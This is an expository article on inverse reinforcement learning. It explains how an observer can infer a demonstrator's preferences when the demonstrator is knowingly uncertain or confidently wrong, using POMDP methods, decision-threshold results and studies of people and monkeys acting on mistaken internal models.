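# Unsure or Mistaken: Telling a Demonstrator's Acknowledged Uncertainty from Confident False Beliefs When Inferring Preferences

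## Background: inferring goals from someone who may be unsure or mistaken

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone wants from what they do. The demonstrator is the person or agent who acts, and the observer is the person or algorithm that draws the inference. The observer infers a reward, a set of numbers that represent what the demonstrator wants and how much.

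Ng and Russell introduced the problem of inferring goals from behaviour to machine learning in 2000, with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Economists had already been working on much the same problem for over a decade, under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both traditions in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They also describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning so far, in which Google Maps inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

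A driver who takes a longer route may like the scenery. She may also want to arrive as fast as possible but think the bridge on the shorter route is shut, or not know whether it is shut and prefer not to risk it. The observer can't infer her preferences from the detour without assuming something about her beliefs. Some models assume that the demonstrator knows what she is unsure about and accounts for it when planning. Others assume that she confidently holds false beliefs. The inferred preferences can depend heavily on which assumption the observer picks.

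### How choices point back to rewards

Most IRL work describes the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has states, which are the ways the world can be at a given moment (a car's position, say), and actions that the demonstrator can take in each state. Its dynamics are the rules that say what follows from each action in each state, usually as probabilities. The reward $r(s,a)$ scores action $a$ in state $s$, and a discount factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus whatever the demonstrator can expect afterwards:

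$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

Here $p(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$, and $V(s')$ is the value of carrying on from there.

If the observer assumed that people always take the action with the highest value, a single odd choice would be enough to rule out a reward that was otherwise correct. Observers therefore usually assume a softmax rule, under which better actions are more frequent but worse ones still happen:

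$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\sigma)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q(s,a')/\sigma)}$$

$\sigma$ controls how noisy the choices are. If two actions are worth 5 and 3, the demonstrator picks the better one about 88 percent of the time when $\sigma = 1$, but only 55 percent of the time when $\sigma = 10$. As $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, the rule reverts to always choosing the best action.

The two traditions explain the noise in a demonstrator's choices differently. In the economists' account, the demonstrator makes no errors. Her choices are deliberate, but they look random to an observer who doesn't see the small factors behind them. Much of the machine-learning work instead gives the agent a bonus for varying its behaviour, or treats the noise as error. Rawat and Rust show that the economists' account and the bonus for variety lead to the same formula if the unseen factors follow a particular bell-like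 distribution.

IRL reverses this process, working from choices back to rewards. The observer considers candidate rewards, computes the action values each implies, and favours those that would have made the observed choices likely. Many rewards usually fit the same choices, including a reward of zero everywhere, as Arora and Doshi (2018) point out in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

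A demonstrator's choices depend on her own forecast of $p(s'|s,a)$, whether or not it is right. Economists commonly assume "rational expectations", meaning that her forecasts match the true probabilities. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, observe that IRL methods had mostly done the same, assuming that the demonstrator knows the real dynamics. This assumption is convenient but often false. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, call the related premise of near-optimal behaviour a big limitation when the human is still learning how the environment works.

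### Hidden states and the belief state

In an MDP, the agent may be uncertain about what an action will do, but it always knows its current state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, illustrate uncertainty about the current state with a robot in an office building. Its sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner. The robot may be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. It might do better to read a sign on the wall than to act as if it were on the more likely floor.

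The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) covers such cases. It adds to the MDP a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. The agent cannot see the state, so it keeps a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and updates it by Bayes' rule as observations arrive.

Kaelbling and colleagues use a two-state example in which the arithmetic fits on one line. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. Opening the prize door earns 10, opening the tiger's door costs 100, and listening costs 1. Listening points to the correct door 85 percent of the time. Suppose the agent starts at fifty-fifty and hears the tiger on the left. Bayes' rule multiplies each state's prior probability by the probability of that sound in that state, then rescales so that the results sum to one:

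$$b(\text{left}) = \frac{0.85 \times 0.5}{0.85 \times 0.5 + 0.15 \times 0.5} = 0.85$$

At a belief of 0.85, opening the right-hand door is worth $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$, so listening again, with a reward of $-1$, is still better. If the second sound also comes from the left, the belief rises to about 0.97 and opening the door becomes worth about 6.7. When the game repeats indefinitely, the best policy is to listen until one side has produced two more sounds than the other. If the agent's hearing is only 65 percent reliable, it has to wait for a difference of five.

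The mathematics treats listening like any other action. Listening is valuable because it changes the belief state, and a better belief state leads to better choices later. A belief-state planner is a demonstrator who chooses in this way, by the value of each action given the belief state, including the value of what the action will reveal. Such a planner needs to remember only the belief state, since the history that produced it adds nothing useful. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) restates the known result that exact planning over beliefs is PSPACE-hard even for a finite number of steps, which in practice limits it to small problems. The exact belief-state planner is therefore an idealisation, for both people and machines.

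### Unsure, mistaken, or running a known risk

Ruth, Omar and Piet are each about to bet on the toss of a coin. Ruth has tested hers for years and knows it is fair. Omar drew his from a bag in which half the coins land heads nine times in ten and the other half only one time in ten. Piet is certain his coin has heads on both sides, but it is an ordinary coin.

Ruth and Omar would accept the same odds on the first toss, since both give heads a probability of one half. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) notes, for coins like these, that the difference between Ruth and Omar's positions may not matter for a single toss. If each of them sees one practice toss come up heads, Omar's probability that he holds a heads-heavy coin rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and his probability of heads on the next toss rises to $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. Ruth's probability of heads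 stays at one half. Omar would have paid for the practice toss, but Ruth would not, because she could learn nothing from it. Piet would not have paid either, but only because he thought he knew the result.

Ruth faces a known risk. She is sure of the law governing outcomes, and that law is random. Omar acknowledges his uncertainty, in that he represents it and takes it into account when choosing. Piet holds a confident false belief. He gives a probability at or near one to something false, so he does not plan for being wrong.

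Statisticians call Ruth's uncertainty aleatoric, meaning that no further information would reduce it, and Omar's epistemic, meaning that more information would (*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, 2019). Which label applies depends on the model. A die roll is random to a gambler but would be predictable to someone who could track the die's exact motion (*Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, 2026). For IRL, the relevant model is the demonstrator's, so the label depends on whether she thinks there is a fact to find out and whether she has some way of finding it.

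This vocabulary doesn't describe Piet well. Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined in terms of a lack of knowledge, but Piet lacks knowledge and isn't uncertain. If he is completely confident, updating by Bayes' rule won't correct his belief, because a possibility with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

A person can also be confidently wrong about a risk. For example, a driver may be sure that her brakes fail one time in a thousand when they really fail one time in ten. She is mistaken about the odds, even though she doesn't claim to know whether the brakes will fail on any given day.

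### Why unknown dynamics can count as a hidden state

Researchers have seldom varied confidence on its own. Work on POMDPs usually places the agent's doubt in the current state and takes its knowledge of the dynamics to be complete and correct; Kaelbling and colleagues say so outright. Reddy and colleagues do the reverse. Their demonstrator sees the state perfectly well and acts near-optimally under an internal model, meaning the dynamics she believes in, which may differ from the real ones. Their examples include a driver skidding on an icy road and people's general tendency to underestimate inertia. An observer who swaps one standard model for the other has thus changed two things, how sure the demonstrator is and what she is sure or unsure about. All four combinations make sense:

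| | Unsure, and knows it | Sure, and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| About the hidden state | An agent listens at the doors before opening one | An agent is certain that the tiger is on the left when it is on the right |
| About the dynamics | A driver on ice tests the brakes because she doesn't know how well the tyres grip | A driver on ice brakes late because she is certain that the tyres grip as they do on a dry road |

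The two rows are more alike than they look. The grip of the tyres, $\theta$, belongs to the dynamics because it determines how likely the car is to stop in time. But the driver can also treat $\theta$ as a hidden, unchanging part of the state, and each time she brakes, she gets evidence about its value. In general, an MDP with partly unknown dynamics becomes a POMDP when the unknown parameters are added to the state, as *Estimation and Control Using Sampling-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) describes the same step as turning uncertainty about the dynamics into uncertainty about the current state.

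The result is a Bayes-adaptive MDP. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) sets out the usual version, in which the agent represents its beliefs about the dynamics as counts. Suppose an action either moves the agent forward or sends it back to the start, and the agent begins with a count of one for each outcome. It then gives "forward" a probability of one half. After three moves forward and one reset, the counts are four and two, and the probability is two thirds. The agent plans over enlarged states, each combining a physical state with the counts. An optimal plan weighs each action by the reward it brings and by what it teaches about the dynamics, just as listening is worthwhile in the tiger problem for what it reveals. The number of enlarged states grows quickly. With five physical states, each reachable from every other, looking ten steps ahead already involves nearly ten million enlarged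 states.

Confident error fits into the same frame. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the formula by which such an agent predicts the next state, an average over everything it thinks the dynamics might be:

$$P(s'|s,b,a) = \int b(\theta)\, T(s'|s,a;\theta)\, d\theta$$

If the belief $b$ puts all its probability on a single value $\hat\theta$, the average reduces to $T(s'|s,a;\hat\theta)$. No later observation changes the belief, so testing the dynamics has no value, and the agent behaves exactly like someone solving an ordinary MDP whose dynamics are $\hat\theta$. If $\hat\theta$ is wrong, this special case of the belief-state planner is the demonstrator that Reddy and colleagues describe.

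So how much probability the demonstrator leaves for being wrong matters more than whether her belief concerns a door, a bridge or the grip of a tyre. In the POMDP framework, Kaelbling and colleagues can score a belief state by the reward it leads the agent to expect, because an agent with a correct model holds beliefs that match the true odds. A demonstrator who is confident in a false model still maximises the reward she expects, but her expectation no longer matches the reward her actions would earn on average.

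### The traveller at the bridge

A traveller has to reach the far side of a river. The bridge route takes 10 minutes if the bridge is open and 60 if it is closed. The long route always takes 40. Before she leaves, she can make a $5 phone call to find out whether the bridge is open.

| Her choice | If the bridge is open | If the bridge is closed |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bridge route | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
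| Take the long route | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Phone first | $5, then either route, knowing that the bridge is open | $5, then either route, knowing that the bridge is closed |

She gives probability $p$ to "open" and values each minute at $w$ dollars. Her reward for a trip is therefore $-w$ times the minutes it takes, minus $5 if she phoned. The observer sees what she does but not $p$, and wants to know $w$.

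The puzzle is a very small version of the Canadian traveller problem, in which roads on a map may be blocked with known probabilities and the traveller wants to get across at the lowest expected cost. *Complexity of Canadian Traveler Problem Variants* (2012) includes a version with remote sensing, in which she can pay to learn the status of a distant road, and proves that version NP-hard even when the alternative routes share no roads. *Theoretical and Experimental Analysis of the Canadian Traveler Problem* (2017) writes the problem as a POMDP whose state combines the traveller's location with the open or blocked status of every road. The puzzle has one doubtful bridge, so there are only two statuses to track and the sums can be done by hand.

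All three conditions from the coin tosses can occur here. If the bridge's status is already settled and she puts $p$ at 0.7, she has acknowledged uncertainty, and she could learn something from the phone call. If the bridge is closed and she puts $p$ at or near 1, she holds a confident false belief. The case becomes a known risk if the bridge is instead a drawbridge that lifts for passing ships at random after she has set out. She might still put $p$ at 0.7, but nobody she phoned would know the answer either.

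## The view that people plan around what they do not know

Suppose the traveller pays $5 to phone and ask whether the bridge is open. An observer who assumes she already knew would have to treat the call as noise or conclude that she likes making phone calls, because she would learn nothing from it. If she is a belief-state planner, she makes the call because she knows she is unsure about the bridge and $5 seems a fair price for avoiding a possible 60-minute trip.

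A lot of ordinary behaviour looks like planning around uncertainty. Drivers check the traffic, patients ask for second opinions, and people carry umbrellas on days when it stays dry. The belief-state view explains these habits without assuming that people have odd preferences. It also includes the fully informed demonstrator as a special case, a planner whose belief puts all its probability on the true state. An observer who adopts this more general model can therefore still conclude that the demonstrator knew everything relevant.

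The view may also explain some of the noise in people's choices. Rawat and Rust cite a 2015 result by Matejka and McKay about an agent that decides how much to learn about its options before choosing one, and that incurs a larger penalty the more it learns. With the right penalty, the agent's choices follow the softmax rule. The result covers a single choice. Rawat and Rust note that to extend it to a series of choices, the modeller would have to include the agent's beliefs in the state, as the belief-state model does.

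### The student and the food trucks

People seem to interpret each other in this way without training. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, showed participants short animations of a hungry student walking across a campus. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes come to the campus, but it has only two parking spots. The student can see one spot from where he starts, but a building hides the other. After each animation, participants rated how much he liked each truck and what he had expected to find in the hidden spot.

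In the best-known animation, the Korean truck is in the near spot. The student walks past it until he can see around the building, finds the Lebanese truck in the far spot, turns back, and eats at the Korean truck. Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food most, even though the Mexican truck never appears. If he had liked Korean food best, he would have stopped at the first truck, and if he had liked Lebanese food best, he would have kept going once he saw the second. He must also have thought there was a decent chance of finding the Mexican truck, or the walk wouldn't have been worth it.

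The researchers' model makes the same inference with probabilities. It treats the student as a belief-state planner, works out how he would walk under many combinations of tastes and initial beliefs, and uses Bayes' rule to find the combinations that best explain his route. Its ratings followed the participants' average ratings very closely for desires and somewhat less closely for beliefs. A simpler version, in which the student knew from the start where every truck was, did worse. It can explain his walk to the corner and back only as a mistake, since a student who knew where the trucks were would have no reason to make that walk.

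This is good evidence about how people judge others. It is weaker evidence that people plan around their uncertainty, because the demonstrator was a cartoon, and people might share a mistaken theory of one another. Still, people rely on that theory all day to predict what others will do, so it is unlikely to be wildly wrong.

### Turning beliefs into states

Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, developed algorithms that infer the rewards of a belief-state planner. They start by replacing the hidden state with the demonstrator's belief, so that the POMDP becomes an MDP whose states are beliefs. The reward for taking action $a$ at belief $b$ is an average over the states she thinks possible:

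$$R(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,R(s,a)$$

If the traveller gives "open" a probability of 0.7, for example, she expects the bridge route to take $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 60 = 25$ minutes, so its reward is $-25w$.

This average is linear in the unknown rewards, and so is the total value of any fixed plan. The claim that her plan was at least as good as another is therefore a linear inequality. The observer writes down one inequality for each alternative plan and keeps the rewards that satisfy all of them.

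Say the traveller phones. She then expects to travel for $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 40 = 19$ minutes, at a price of $5. For phoning to be her best plan, it has to beat both taking the bridge route and taking the long route without calling:

$$-19w - 5 \ge -25w \qquad\text{and}\qquad -19w - 5 \ge -40w$$

The first inequality requires $w$ to be at least $0.83 a minute, and the second only $0.24. So the observer learns that she values her time at about $50 an hour or more.

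The traveller has only three plans to compare. A general POMDP has infinitely many, because a plan specifies an action for every possible belief, and beliefs vary continuously. Choi and Kim therefore make only a finite number of comparisons. In one version of the problem, the observer has the expert's complete policy as a flowchart, in which each box gives an action and each arrow shows which box comes next after a given observation. The algorithm compares this policy with slightly altered ones at the beliefs the expert reaches.

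The number of alternative policies depends heavily on which alterations are allowed. In Heaven/Hell, one of Choi and Kim's test problems, an agent in a maze can visit a priest to learn which of two places is heaven. Allowing every one-step change to the policy produced more than four quadrillion alternatives. Choi and Kim reduced this to 3,260 using a theorem from Kaelbling and colleagues, under which it is mostly enough to change what the expert does after a single observation.

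Many rewards usually satisfy the comparisons, so Choi and Kim choose among them using a heuristic from Ng and Russell. They look for the reward under which the expert's policy outperforms the alternatives by the largest total margin, with a penalty for giving non-zero rewards to too many things. The objective and constraints are linear, so a standard linear program can find this reward.

More often the observer has only records of what the expert did and observed, not a flowchart. Choi and Kim first apply Bayes' rule to each record to reconstruct the expert's belief at every step. They describe the unknown reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as being at a certain location, and calculate how much of each feature the expert collects on average. The algorithm then starts with guessed weights, solves the POMDP to find the best policy under them, compares the features this policy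 would collect with the expert's, and adjusts the weights. It repeats these steps until the two roughly match.

### How well it works

In the tiger problem, the expert's policy was worth 1.93. Choi and Kim tried three versions of the algorithm on 2,000 sampled records. Two recovered rewards that led to a policy of the same value, and the third recovered rewards that led to a policy worth 1.79.

A method can recover an expert's behaviour without recovering her rewards. When Choi and Kim supplied the tiger policy itself, their method found a reward equivalent to $-1$ for listening, $-100$ for meeting the tiger and 5.68 for the prize. The true value of the prize was 10, but the recovered and true rewards lead to exactly the same behaviour. Another set of rewards has the right values for the prize and the tiger but gives 3.05 for listening. It is slightly closer to the truth by the usual measure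 of distance, yet it leads to a different policy that is worth only 1.02. Choi and Kim reasonably judge a recovered reward by the behaviour it produces, but an observer who used their recovered reward to learn how much the demonstrator valued the prize would underestimate it by almost half.

The method did worst on Rock Sample, a problem in which a rover crosses a small map with three rocks and has only a noisy sensor to tell it which ones are worth sampling. Given the expert's policy, the method found a reward under which that policy was optimal, as intended. But another policy was also optimal under that reward, and it scored 13.42 below the expert's 21.11 on the true reward. Choi and Kim suspect the problem lies in their rule of thumb for choosing among the surviving rewards. They also point out that passing their finite set of comparisons is necessary but not sufficient for a reward to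 be right.

### What the observer must already know

The observer first needs every part of the POMDP except its rewards, including the demonstrator's prior, which is her belief before she has observed anything.

A different prior alone can greatly change the inferred preference. If the traveller had given "open" a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.7, she would have had less reason to phone, so the same $5 call would imply that she values her time at $150 an hour or more.

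An observer working from records also has to know what the demonstrator observed. This is easy enough for a robot that logs its sensor readings but much harder for a driver, since a roadside camera doesn't show what she saw in her mirror. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) relaxes part of this requirement by covering the case where the observer doesn't know how likely the agent was to make each observation in each state.

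Choi and Kim also assume, less visibly, that a single set of probabilities describes both the environment and the expert's reasoning about it. So their expert may be unsure where the tiger is, but she is never wrong about how reliable her hearing is.

These methods also require a lot of computation. The algorithms that work from records took between 4 and 10 seconds on the tiny tiger problem. On Rock Sample, which has 129 states, they took from a little over two hours to nearly nine, depending on the algorithm and the features. Across the experiments, about 79 percent of the time went on solving POMDPs for intermediate guesses at the reward. Computers have improved a great deal since 2011, but each new guess still requires solving another planning problem. Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales*, designed an algorithm to reduce both this computation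 and the large amount of data that earlier methods need when the expert and the observer have different information.

### Why uncertain decisions reveal more

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that, in one important respect, an uncertain demonstrator is better than an informed one for an observer trying to infer preferences.

They study single yes-or-no decisions, a setting known as inverse decision theory. They show that it is a special case of IRL in a POMDP with two states and two actions. Their running example is an emergency room doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. He sees the patient's records and test results, $x$, which give a probability $q(x)$ that the patient is having one. He can err by treating a patient who doesn't need treatment or by failing to treat one who does.

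In principle, there are four numbers to infer, one for each combination of decision and truth. Laidlaw and Russell prove that only one of them matters for his choices. After rescaling, an unnecessary treatment costs $c$, a missed heart attack costs $1-c$, and correct decisions cost nothing. Treating the patient then has an expected cost of $c(1-q)$, and not treating has an expected cost of $(1-c)q$. Treating is at least as good when

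$$c(1-q) \le (1-c)q, \qquad\text{that is, when } q(x) \ge c.$$

So an optimal doctor treats exactly the patients whose probability of a heart attack reaches the threshold $c$. If he thinks a missed heart attack is nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, $c$ is 0.1 and he treats everyone with a risk of 10 percent or more.

The observer can now infer the doctor's threshold from his choices. Suppose the doctor treats a patient with a 12 percent risk and sends home one with an 8 percent risk. His threshold must lie between 0.08 and 0.12, so he considers a missed heart attack between 7 and 12 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Seeing his choice for a patient with a 10 percent risk would narrow the range. Seeing his choices for patients with risks of 1 percent or 95 percent would add nothing, because the observer already knows what the doctor would do with them.

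How many decisions does the observer need? Laidlaw and Russell show that

$$m \ge \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\epsilon}$$

decisions are enough to estimate $c$ to within $\epsilon$, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. Here $p_c$ measures how common patients are near the threshold. The reasoning is fairly simple. The estimate can only be off by more than $\epsilon$ if no patient turned up with a risk just below the threshold, or none with a risk just above it. Each new patient has a chance of at least $p_c\epsilon$ of falling in either gap, so the chance that a gap stays empty shrinks exponentially as patients arrive.

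If patients' risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then $p_c = 1$, and 185 decisions are enough to estimate $c$ to within 0.02 with 95 percent confidence. If patients near the threshold are ten times rarer, the number rises to 1,845. Laidlaw and Russell prove a matching lower bound, so no method could reduce these numbers by more than a constant factor.

Now suppose that a perfect test tells the doctor who is having a heart attack. He treats those patients and nobody else, and he would do so whether his threshold were 0.01 or 0.99. Every decision he makes is correct, and none of them reveals anything about how he weighs the two mistakes. Laidlaw and Russell prove that without uncertainty, any method of estimating $c$ will, for some values of $c$, miss by a given margin at least half the time, however many decisions it uses. (The margin can be anything below a quarter.)

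The same is true outside medicine. No government would quarantine a traveller whom a perfectly accurate test had cleared, so an observer learns nothing from that decision about how the government weighs liberty against public health. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, the government has to trade one against the other. Deciding under uncertainty is in effect choosing between gambles, and economists have long used such choices to measure people's preferences.

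The observer needs a range of cases, some of them close to the point where the doctor changes his mind. More uncertainty does not always help. If every patient had a risk of exactly 50 percent, the doctor would be as uncertain as possible, but the observer would learn only whether the doctor's threshold was above or below one half.

### Doctors who don't use all the evidence

Real doctors are busy and may overlook things. Laidlaw and Russell model this by supposing that the doctor considers only some of the possible decision rules and picks the best of those. For instance, he might look only at blood pressure and heart rate.

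If the observer knows which evidence the demonstrator ignores, the problem hardly changes. The observer replaces $q(x)$ with the probability of a heart attack given blood pressure and heart rate alone, and looks for the threshold on that scale. The formula for the number of decisions stays the same. The proof does require that raising $c$ never turns a decision not to treat into a decision to treat. Any rule based on a fixed selection of the evidence meets this condition.

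Inferring the doctor's preferences is harder if the observer doesn't know which evidence the doctor uses. A decision that looks reckless given the full file may be quite cautious given blood pressure alone, so the observer may have to work out what the doctor is looking at as well as what he cares about. Laidlaw and Russell show that this is still possible under a further smoothness condition, and they give an example where the condition fails and $c$ cannot be recovered. It also takes more data, because doubling the precision now requires roughly four times as many decisions instead of twice as many. The number of decisions needed grows with the variety of rules the doctor might be using, but if he relies on only a few pieces of evidence, it rises only with the logarithm of how many pieces are in the file.

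These results would not hold under the weaker assumption that the doctor is nearly optimal, with an expected loss slightly above the minimum. Laidlaw and Russell show that this assumption doesn't identify $c$ even with unlimited data. Knowing how someone falls short of optimal therefore helps the observer more than knowing that they fall short only slightly.

But the doctor in these models still knows how his evidence relates to the patient's condition. If he looks only at blood pressure, he knows how often patients with a given blood pressure are having a heart attack. Laidlaw and Russell also allow a doctor who gives the wrong weight to some of the evidence, which is closer to a false belief. Even he sets his cut-off as if he knew exactly how likely a heart attack was at each value of his flawed score.

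### Whose probabilities?

The main objection to this approach is that it assumes the demonstrator and the observer both know the true probabilities. In Laidlaw and Russell's analysis, the doctor chooses his rule using the real distribution of patients and heart attacks, and the observer uses the same distribution to calculate $q(x)$. They acknowledge that this assumption is "rarely satisfied in practice", and reply that statisticians have many methods for estimating these distributions from data.

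That reply works fairly well for the observer. A hospital can follow up its patients and estimate how often people with certain symptoms were having a heart attack. These estimates will contain errors, and *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) examines the effects of such errors in sequential problems. In the paper's setting, people say which of two trajectories they prefer, as they do when developers train a chatbot on human feedback. The learner can't see the underlying states, so it tracks them with a POMDP estimated from data. Errors in the POMDP cause errors in the learner's beliefs, which distort the rewards it infers.

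Zolnouri and Cayci distinguish between the error caused by too few comparisons and the error caused by a wrong model. Collecting more comparisons reduces only the first, and the second remains as long as the model stays fixed.

Whether errors in the beliefs build up over time depends on how quickly the past stops mattering. Zolnouri and Cayci's guarantee requires that

$$\alpha = (1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi) < 1$$

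where $\kappa_P$ measures how much the possible next states overlap for two different starting states, and $\kappa_\Phi$ does the same for observations. With $\alpha = 0.75$, for example, the expected error in the beliefs never exceeds four times the bound on the error added at each step. The condition fails for any hidden fact that stays put. A closed bridge stays closed, so $\kappa_P$ is zero and $\alpha$ can't be less than 1. The learner's beliefs might still be accurate in such cases, but this theorem doesn't promise it.

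The reply is much less convincing for the demonstrator. The observer can learn how likely the patients' heart attacks were by following them up, but the doctor acted on how likely he *thought* they were. If he overestimates every risk, he will treat people whose true risk is below his threshold, and the observer will mistake this for a greater fear of missing a heart attack.

This matters for one application that Laidlaw and Russell propose, which is to estimate $c$ separately for different groups, such as patients with and without insurance, and treat a difference as a sign of unfairness. A doctor who cared equally about both groups but misjudged the risks in one of them could fail this test. His misjudgment would be a real problem, but better information might fix it.

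If we assume that the doctor knows the true risks, we are assuming rational expectations, as economists do. Rawat and Rust call this a strong identifying assumption. It is attractive because the observer can estimate the true probabilities from data, treat the demonstrator's beliefs as known, and concentrate on the rewards. The assumption is most plausible for people who make the same kind of decision often and soon find out whether they were right. A commuter probably has a good idea of how often the bridge on her route is closed, but a tourist crossing it may not.

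The belief-state framework does not require the demonstrator to have correct beliefs. An observer who knew the tourist's prior could use it in place of the true odds, and the inequalities for $w$ would still work. An observer who doesn't know her prior has to infer it along with her preferences. The food-truck model infers the student's beliefs about where the trucks are, but it still assumes that he understands how walking and seeing work.

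Inferring beliefs is easier if the observer already knows the rewards. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study in which Anderson and colleagues inferred how professional tennis players thought the direction of a serve affected their chances of winning a game. The researchers could safely assume that the players wanted to win, so with some restrictions on the form the beliefs could take, they could infer them from where the players served.

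## The view that people act on a wrong model they trust

Most research on false beliefs, like the tennis study that Rawat and Rust describe, relies on known rewards. The researchers give someone a goal, watch what she does, and look for the beliefs that would make her actions sensible.

Reddy and colleagues simulated a player who uses arrow keys to bring a dot to a target. Each press changes the dot's speed by one unit per step, and the dot keeps moving until she slows it down, but she thinks each press just moves the dot by one unit. Suppose the target is 18 units to the right and she has to get within 2 units of it. She presses the right key seven times, and on the last step the dot jumps from 15 to 21. She immediately switches to the left key, but the dot is now moving at seven units a step and coasts to 49 before it turns round.

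An observer who assumes that the player understands the controls has to conclude that she likes overshooting or makes random mistakes. Random mistakes are a poor explanation, because the softmax rule makes serious mistakes rare and she repeats the same one again and again. Assuming more noise doesn't help, because a very noisy player would press keys in all directions. She always presses towards the target, which is correct by her own understanding of the controls.

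The view is attractive mainly because it explains errors that are large, repeated and all of one kind without giving the demonstrator strange preferences. There is also evidence that real people misunderstand motion in roughly this way. Reddy and colleagues cite a 1981 study by Caramazza, McCloskey and Green, in which people's judgements about projectiles were closer to Aristotelian physics than to Newton's. Trusting one model also makes planning much easier, because the demonstrator doesn't have to do the belief-state planner's calculations.

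### A cursor driven by a monkey's brain

Some of the best evidence comes from monkeys. In *Learning an Internal Dynamics Model from Control Demonstration*, Golub, Chase and Yu (2013) studied a monkey that moved a computer cursor through a brain-machine interface, which converts the firing of neurons into cursor movements. The monkey saw the cursor with a slight delay, so it had to predict the cursor's current position. The researchers used the known target and the recorded control signals to jointly estimate the delay, the monkey's running predictions, and the internal model behind those predictions. This internal model differed from the interface's real dynamics and explained the neural signals significantly better than those dynamics did.

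Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, extended the work to two monkeys. The experimenters had set the interface's rules themselves, so they knew the real dynamics exactly:

$$x_t = A x_{t-1} + B u_t + b$$

Here $x_t$ is the cursor's position and velocity, and $u_t$ is the activity of the recorded neurons. The internal model has the same form but its own values for $A$, $B$ and $b$. To estimate them, the researchers assumed, in place of a known reward, that the monkey always aimed straight at the target from wherever it thought the cursor was.

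Both monkeys hit nearly every target, on average in under a second. The cursor went more or less straight on most trials, but on some it wandered, as if the monkey had stopped paying attention. Even on those trials, the neural commands pointed at the target, according to the estimated internal model. The mismatch between the internal model and the real interface explained about 65 percent of the cursor's errors (70 percent for one monkey and 59 percent for the other).

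A flexible enough set of beliefs can make almost any behaviour look sensible, so the checks matter. Golub and colleagues measured the errors on trials left out of the fitting. They also simulated monkeys with accurate internal models and noisy neurons, and there the estimated internal model did worse than the real rules, the opposite of what happened with the real monkeys. Noise alone is therefore unlikely to have produced the result.

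The monkeys' success may also help explain how a false model could last, because an animal that hits nearly every target has little reason to revise its model of the cursor.

The method failed when the researchers gave it only the cursor's movements, without the neural commands. The internal models it then produced explained the errors no better than the real rules did, and sometimes worse. In IRL terms, the neural commands are the monkey's actions and the cursor's movements are their results. An observer who sees a car slide through a junction, but not when the driver braked, is in a similar position.

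Neuroscientists have since used the method as a routine correction. *Constraints on neural redundancy*, for instance, analyses neural activity according to how the animal thinks the interface works rather than how the interface actually works. But the method estimates a single set of rules for each animal, so it can show that those rules are wrong but not how sure of them the animal was.

### What learners think the buttons do

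People, unlike monkeys, can say what they believe. Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths (2012), in *Inferring learners' knowledge from observed actions*, used this to check their inferences. They list the transition models $T$ that a student might believe in, and apply Bayes' rule to her actions $a$ in the states $s$ where she took them:

$$p(T \mid a, s) \propto p(a \mid T, s)\, p(T)$$

The prior $p(T)$ can include what teachers know about common misconceptions. The researchers find $p(a \mid T, s)$ by solving the MDP as if $T$ were true and applying the softmax rule. Suppose a student who wants to send a spaceship left presses the blue button. She would do this 80 percent of the time if she thought blue meant left, and 10 percent of the time if she thought blue moved the ship at random. If the two beliefs start out equally likely, one press raises the probability of "blue means left" to 89 percent,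 and a second press in the same situation raises it to about 98 percent.

In the researchers' experiment, 25 people learned to fly such a ship. They alternated between testing buttons and writing flight plans, which were series of button presses meant to take the ship to a given place. They could record what they thought each button did in drop-down menus. For the buttons that people used, the model's best guess matched their stated beliefs in 73 percent of flight plans. When a plan was ambiguous even to a human observer, the model usually spread its probability over all the beliefs that fitted the plan.

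Rafferty and colleagues also analysed an educational game in which 127 students played a microbe and bought mitochondria and chloroplasts to survive. The researchers used the purchases on one level to infer how many of each a student thought best. These inferred beliefs predicted the students' ability scores on a later test. Scores were highest for students who seemed to think moderate numbers were best, which makes sense because the microbe needs both parts but having too many wastes resources.

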